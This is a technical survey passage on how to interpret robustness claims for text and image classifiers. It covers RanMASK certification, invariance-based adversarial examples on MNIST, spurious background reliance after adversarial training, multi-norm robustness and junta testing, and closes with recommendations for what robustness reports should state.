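The clearest evidence about robust text classifiers comes from RanMASK, by Zeng and colleagues. It resembles randomized ablation for images but hides random words instead of pixels before each vote. *MaskPure* (2024) reports these figures for RanMASK on AG News, a dataset of news items sorted by topic. The last column shows the largest number of words that can be changed with more than half of the texts still labeled correctly.

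| Words hidden | Accuracy | Certified changes, median |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 |

If 90% of the words in each copy of a long text are hidden, the chance that a copy shows none of five changed words is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The attacker can therefore affect at most 41% of the votes. By the rule for ablation, the label is safe if it has more than 91% of the votes. With seven changed words, more than half of the copies show at least one, so even a unanimous vote would not guarantee the label.

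The published figures use a slightly less demanding condition and estimate one of its terms instead of bounding it, so they are not strict proofs. MaskPure's defence certified at most two words, with 94.0% accuracy, but the paper warns that its comparison with RanMASK is not entirely fair.

These results are evidence of redundancy in the text rather than of reliance on a few tokens. Each vote uses a different tenth of the words, yet the classifier still identifies the topic of 91% of the texts, because many small samples of a news item reveal its topic.

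*RobustMask* (2025) applies the same method to search engines, where an attacker edits a document to raise its ranking. A model compares two documents many times with random words hidden, and a vote decides which is more relevant.

Certificates are useful here because tests with particular attacks can be misleading. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a randomly masked model resisted attacks best with one masked copy of the input and became more vulnerable with more copies. It concluded that most of this apparent robustness came from randomness that interfered with the attack. A second model, which used gradients to choose which words to mask, became harder to attack as it masked more words.

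Voting over masked copies cannot help when one word carries essential information. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* studies a task in which the model has to find a path through a graph, and a single token in the question names the destination. Masking 90% of the tokens would hide the destination in about 90% of the copies. A correct model has to depend on the destination token, because an attacker who replaces it changes the question and therefore the whole answer.

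## What dependence on few inputs means for robustness claims

A robustness score is the share of examples on which a classifier keeps the right label under a stated attack. A classifier can get a high score by using many input features or few, and it may be using the wrong ones. If it ignores a feature, changing that feature alone won't change its label, even when it should. The usual score doesn't count this as an error.

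### When the true class changes

In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues drew attention to excessive invariance, a classifier's failure to respond to changes that alter the true class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes of this kind. The resulting invariance-based examples change the true class but not the classifier's label, the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples. For example, altering 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a robust classifier may still label it a 3.

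Whether such examples must exist depends on the attack budget ε. For a given input, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns it into a member of another class. If ε is larger than ε* and the classifier keeps its label under every change of size up to ε, it must be wrong about some of the changed inputs. Choosing a smaller ε avoids this, but then larger changes that don't alter the true class may still change the classifier's label. In one photograph, pasting a pineapple over a goldfinch changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier should respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but any ℓ2 budget either allows both changes or excludes both. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because we could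 use it to label any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the only image dataset on which networks of the time withstood large perturbations. For each digit, their program searched the training set for the closest image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit towards it within the perturbation budget. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of original and altered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

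| Alteration | Successful |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, by program (about 25 pixels) | 55% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, by program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues certified that a classifier keeps the right label on 87% of test digits under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. On the program's images at that budget, the classifier returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, which the change often makes wrong. If the hand-edited digits are typical, a change within the budget can alter the true class of 88% of digits. At least 75% of digits must then have both a certificate and a possible change that makes the certified label wrong.

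Robust networks did worse than ordinary ones on the successful alterations. With ℓ0 alterations, an ordinary network agreed with people on 80% of the images, compared with 38% for a network designed to resist ℓ0 attacks. With ℓ∞ alterations up to 0.3, the ordinary network agreed on 33% and a network trained against that budget agreed on 0%. The 0% is almost true by definition, since a network that gives the same answer under every change up to 0.3 will still give it when such a change alters the correct label. The results for networks trained with budgets below 0.1 are more informative, because even these did worse than the ordinary network.

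A classifier can be excessively invariant even if it relies on a feature that uses every pixel, such as the number of pixels brighter than ½. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this number helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even after ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, although it presumably has little to do with being an 8.

A simplified version of their mathematical example shows that a junta can have the same fault. The true class is the sign of x₁, which equals ½ or −½. Another coordinate, x₂, equals 1 or −1 and agrees with the true class on 99% of the collected data, but only because the collectors removed unusual cases. Suppose a benchmark uses an ℓ∞ budget of 0.9 and scores classifiers by the original labels. The sign of x₂ and the sign of x₁ are both 1-juntas, but the first has a robust accuracy of 99%, while the second, the correct rule, scores 0%.

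If we know that x₂ is irrelevant, we can randomise it during training. Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar on MNIST by letting the adversary rotate and shift each digit slightly before adding its perturbation. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary network.

### Reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training often makes networks rely more on spurious features. These features, such as the water behind a duck, predict the label in the training data but, unlike core features, do not help determine the true class.

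Their theory concerns linear regression on Gaussian inputs and covers an ℓ1 adversary, which can change any coordinates as long as the absolute changes add up to at most ε. Each type of adversary can move a linear prediction by up to ε times a norm of the weights. That norm is the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 adversary, the Euclidean length for an ℓ2 adversary, and the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ adversary.

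Suppose, as an extreme case, that the correct output is y = x₁ and a spurious feature x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) both predict perfectly. With (1, 0), an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ adversary can move the prediction by ε. With (½, ½), the ℓ1 adversary can move it by only 0.5ε and the ℓ2 adversary by about 0.71ε, so training against either of them favours using the spurious feature. Training against the ℓ∞ adversary favours neither set of weights, because it can move both predictions by ε.

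If the spurious feature has a larger scale, so that x₂ = 3x₁, training against an ℓ∞ adversary makes the model drop the core feature x₁ completely. A weight of ⅓ on x₂ alone predicts y perfectly, and the adversary can then change the prediction by at most ε/3. If x₂ later becomes independent of x₁ while keeping its scale, this model's mean squared error is twice the variance of y, which is worse than always predicting zero.

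The ℓ1 and ℓ2 adversaries make the model use more coordinates, while the ℓ∞ adversary can make it use fewer, and in both cases the model may rely on the wrong ones.

Moayeri and colleagues then examined 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten with an ℓ2 adversary and ten with an ℓ∞ adversary. On the ImageNet-9 dataset, they measured how much accuracy fell when objects were pasted onto random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from other images of the same class. Accuracy fell more than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. The ResNet50 with the strongest ℓ2 training lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet50. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of training images show land birds on land or water birds on water. When this pattern was broken, accuracy fell more than in ordinary networks for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of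 the ten ℓ∞ networks.

Adversarial training also reduces ordinary accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet50 classified 56.1% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.8% after ordinary training. To allow for this, the researchers divided each network's accuracy on unusual images by its accuracy on ImageNet. For images with added blur or noise, which leave the background in place, the ratio was about the same for all the networks. For ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unfamiliar settings and positions, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. This supports the explanation based on backgrounds, although ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation.

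Results for the ℓ∞ adversary are mixed. A few ℓ∞ networks seemed to rely on backgrounds less than ordinary networks did, which the theory does not explain. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) gives conditions under which this can happen. In its model, ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on the spurious feature in a broad range of cases if that feature is moderately correlated with the label. If the correlation is very strong, they do so only when the core feature separates the classes more clearly than the spurious one. The experiments use linear classifiers and two synthetic features, so it is uncertain how often photographs meet these conditions. According to an ImageNet study cited in *Corner Cases* (2025), the training data may also matter more than the training method.

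A spurious feature can raise a robustness score. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green so that the tint predicted the class, then trained networks on them in the ordinary way. The more reliable the tint, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images were tinted the same way. Accuracy under attack rose by up to four times as much as accuracy on unattacked images.

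### Robustness to more than one adversary

The earlier sections showed that ℓ0 and ℓ∞ adversaries favour opposite kinds of classifier. In the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, one strong coordinate usually equals the label y, and many weak ones have mean ηy. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that no classifier in this model can resist both an ℓ1 adversary with a budget of 2 and an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 2η.

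The ℓ1 adversary can reverse the strong coordinate of a positive input, and the ℓ∞ adversary can raise every weak coordinate of a negative input by 2η. The altered inputs have the same distribution, with a strong coordinate that is usually −1 and weak coordinates with mean +η. Any label the classifier gives is therefore wrong for one of the two. The same is true with the classes exchanged, so the error averaged over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than a constant classifier's. The proof also works if the ℓ1 adversary is replaced by an ℓ0 adversary that can change one coordinate.

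Trained networks show a milder conflict. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/255 classified 71.0% of images correctly under those attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 for each image. Training on whichever attack was worse for each image raised accuracy against this choice of attacks from 16.4% to 61.1%. The best result one could expect was 66.2%, the accuracy of a network trained and tested against ℓ1 attacks alone.

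On MNIST, networks trained separately against ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks did well against their own attack, but a network trained against all three was right only about half of the time. Its accuracy had looked much higher under gradient-based attacks because it had learned to output zero for any pixel below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can push a black pixel past the threshold, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so gradient-based attacks miss this change. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) raised a related concern, that some published accuracies might fall if the attacks restarted from several random points.

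Union accuracy is the share of inputs on which a classifier withstands every attack on a list, and it can't be calculated from the classifier's accuracy under each attack alone. If a classifier withstands each of two attacks on half of its inputs, its union accuracy can be anything from 0% to 50%, depending on how much the two halves overlap. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) describes both extremes and trains networks to increase the union accuracy that a verifier can prove.

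*S2O* (2026) reported the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, at two sets of budgets. Both sets have an ℓ1 budget of 12, which lets an attacker completely change 12 of an image's 3,072 colour values, enough to repaint four pixels, or shift all 3,072 by about 1/255. The result therefore doesn't show that the classifier can withstand an attacker who repaints ten pixels.

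An attacker can also combine attacks. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network that was right on 83.8% of digits when the attacker chose between an ℓ∞ perturbation and a small rotation and shift. When the attacker could mix weaker versions of the two, accuracy fell to 62.6%.

### When a classifier should ignore inputs

Using few inputs is not a fault if the coordinates a classifier uses determine the true class of every input it may receive, including attacked ones. Changing the ignored coordinates then cannot change the true class, so ignoring them cannot cause excessive invariance. In MNIST, for example, a classifier can safely ignore the corner pixels as long as the digits stay in the centre.

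The reply fails when inputs are redundant. A coordinate that adds no information on clean data can become essential when an adversary corrupts others, as in the earlier example of copied bits.

A robustness claim also needs care when inputs are only weakly predictive. Dropping them can be the best response to an ℓ∞ adversary, but it lowers clean accuracy and brings no benefit if nobody attacks.

Adversarial training favours features that predict the training labels and that the chosen adversary cannot easily change, whether or not they are relevant to the true class. Image backgrounds, for example, are irrelevant to the true class but predictive in the data. Showing that a classifier ignores the right features therefore requires knowledge of the task as well as a robustness score.

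### Measuring dependence by replacement

To test whether a classifier f relies mainly on a set J of coordinates, we can keep an input's values on J and replace the rest with those of another randomly chosen example. The replacement rate R is the probability that this changes f's predicted label. The test uses the same set J for every input, so it measures global reliance, unlike a saliency map for one image.

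If the coordinates are independent, R determines how close f is to a junta on J to within a factor of two. Suppose that for some fixed values on J, f returns +1 with probability q. Two independent ways of filling in the other coordinates give different labels with probability 2q(1 − q). The best junta on J errs with probability min(q, 1 − q), which is at least half of that and at most all of it. Averaging over the values on J gives

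R/2 ≤ distance from f to the nearest junta on J ≤ R

For majority on a long string with half of the bits in J, R is 33% and the distance is 25%. *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* (Tal and Yuan, 2026) uses an equivalent inequality, stated in terms of the Fourier weight on sets that contain at least one bit outside J.

Real coordinates are correlated, so replacing those outside J with values from another example produces inputs that never occur, such as a cat's left half joined to a truck's right half. The label may change because the image is strange. The upper bound still holds for any distribution, because some example must work at least as well as the average one as a source of replacement values. If we always fill in from that example, we get a function that depends only on J and disagrees with f on at most a fraction R of real inputs. A low R therefore shows that f is close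 to a junta on J.

A high rate of label changes when we keep a few inputs and replace the rest doesn't show that a classifier is far from every function of a few inputs. Suppose all the bits are copies of one fair bit. Majority is then at distance zero from a dictator, a function that outputs a single input bit. But if we keep one bit and replace the rest with those from another example, majority's label changes half of the time.

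We could instead use a generative model to redraw the other coordinates from their distribution given the values on J. If the model is good, the filled-in inputs are realistic and both bounds hold. But this does not test how f responds to inputs that could not occur naturally, which an attacker may create.

The background test of Moayeri and colleagues is a practical version of replacement with a useful control. Both sets of images have new backgrounds, so both look somewhat unnatural, and the difference between them mainly reflects the background's class. But the set of unchanged pixels depends on where the object is in each image, so the test does not show whether a network is a junta.

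Measuring R for one set J takes little compute, because a few thousand replacements are enough for an estimate. Finding a good J is much harder, since there are more than 10^128 ways to choose 100 pixels out of 784. We can search by repeatedly dropping the pixel whose replacement matters least, and then measure R on fresh examples. A suitable J may exist even if this search doesn't find one.

### What junta testing offers

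A junta tester checks whether a good J exists, without necessarily finding it, by choosing inputs and seeing only the function's outputs. It must usually accept exact k-juntas and usually reject functions that differ from every k-junta on at least a fraction ε of inputs. According to Tal and Yuan, the best standard method needs about k log k + k/ε queries, regardless of the number of coordinates. The tester may give either answer for a function that is nearly but not exactly a k-junta, and a trained network that relies on few inputs is probably such a function.

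Tolerant junta testing removes this gap. The tester must distinguish functions within ε₁ of some k-junta from those at least ε₂ away from every k-junta. Chen, Patel and Servedio (2025), in *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*, gave the best known method for ordinary computers. For a fixed gap between ε₁ and ε₂, it needs

2^Õ(k^(1/3))

queries. For k = 1,000, the cube root is 10, and 2^10 is only about 1,000. But the Õ hides powers of log k, and a single factor of log₂ k would already raise the number of queries to about 10^30.

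Quantum computers can sometimes test for dependence on few inputs with fewer queries. Tal and Yuan consider functions whose correlation with the best k-junta is either at least τ or at most τ²/2. A quantum tester can distinguish the two cases with a number of queries polynomial in k/τ, while a classical one needs at least k^Ω(log(1/τ)). The advantage is clearest when τ is small, but a correlation of 0.01 means the junta agrees with the function on just 50.5% of inputs, which is far from predicting a network well. Each quantum query would also require running the network on a superposition of inputs.

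A more basic problem is that these methods measure distance on uniformly random inputs, which look like static to an image network. If the network gives nearly all static the same label, it is close to a constant function on those inputs and passes the test for every k, however it classifies photographs.

Distribution-free testing avoids this problem. In *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error*, Chen, Pires and colleagues (2025) explain that the tester can choose its own inputs and also draw samples from an unknown distribution, on which it measures distance. Up to logarithmic factors, k/ε queries and samples are enough. But the guarantee of acceptance again covers only exact juntas. If the tester repeatedly accepts a network, the network is probably close to a junta on real photographs. A rejection shows only that the network is not exactly a k-junta, which we would usually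 have assumed anyway.

### What to report

A robustness claim should therefore state:

- the adversary, and whether the figure comes from a proof or from particular attacks, which a better attack might beat;
- the radius, and how often a change within that radius alters the class in the eyes of people;
- the distribution of the test inputs, with results on data that break likely spurious correlations, such as familiar objects on unusual backgrounds;
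- the clean accuracy, since a constant classifier is perfectly stable but useless;
- a test of whether the label changes when it should.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) report most of this for MNIST networks in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. The attack in the table is a gradient-based ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.3. The last column uses hand-altered digits from the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues.

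| Training | Original digits | Under attack | Agreement with people on altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, with altered digits included | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Without the last column, the second network would seem better than the third on every measure. The third network's training included 500 altered digits that people had labeled. When the researchers added these digits only after adversarial training, accuracy under attack fell to 52.1% and agreement with people was 67.0%. Each of the last two columns is based on only 100 images, so the differences between the second and third networks could be partly due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall in agreement from 80.0% to 57.9% after adversarial training.
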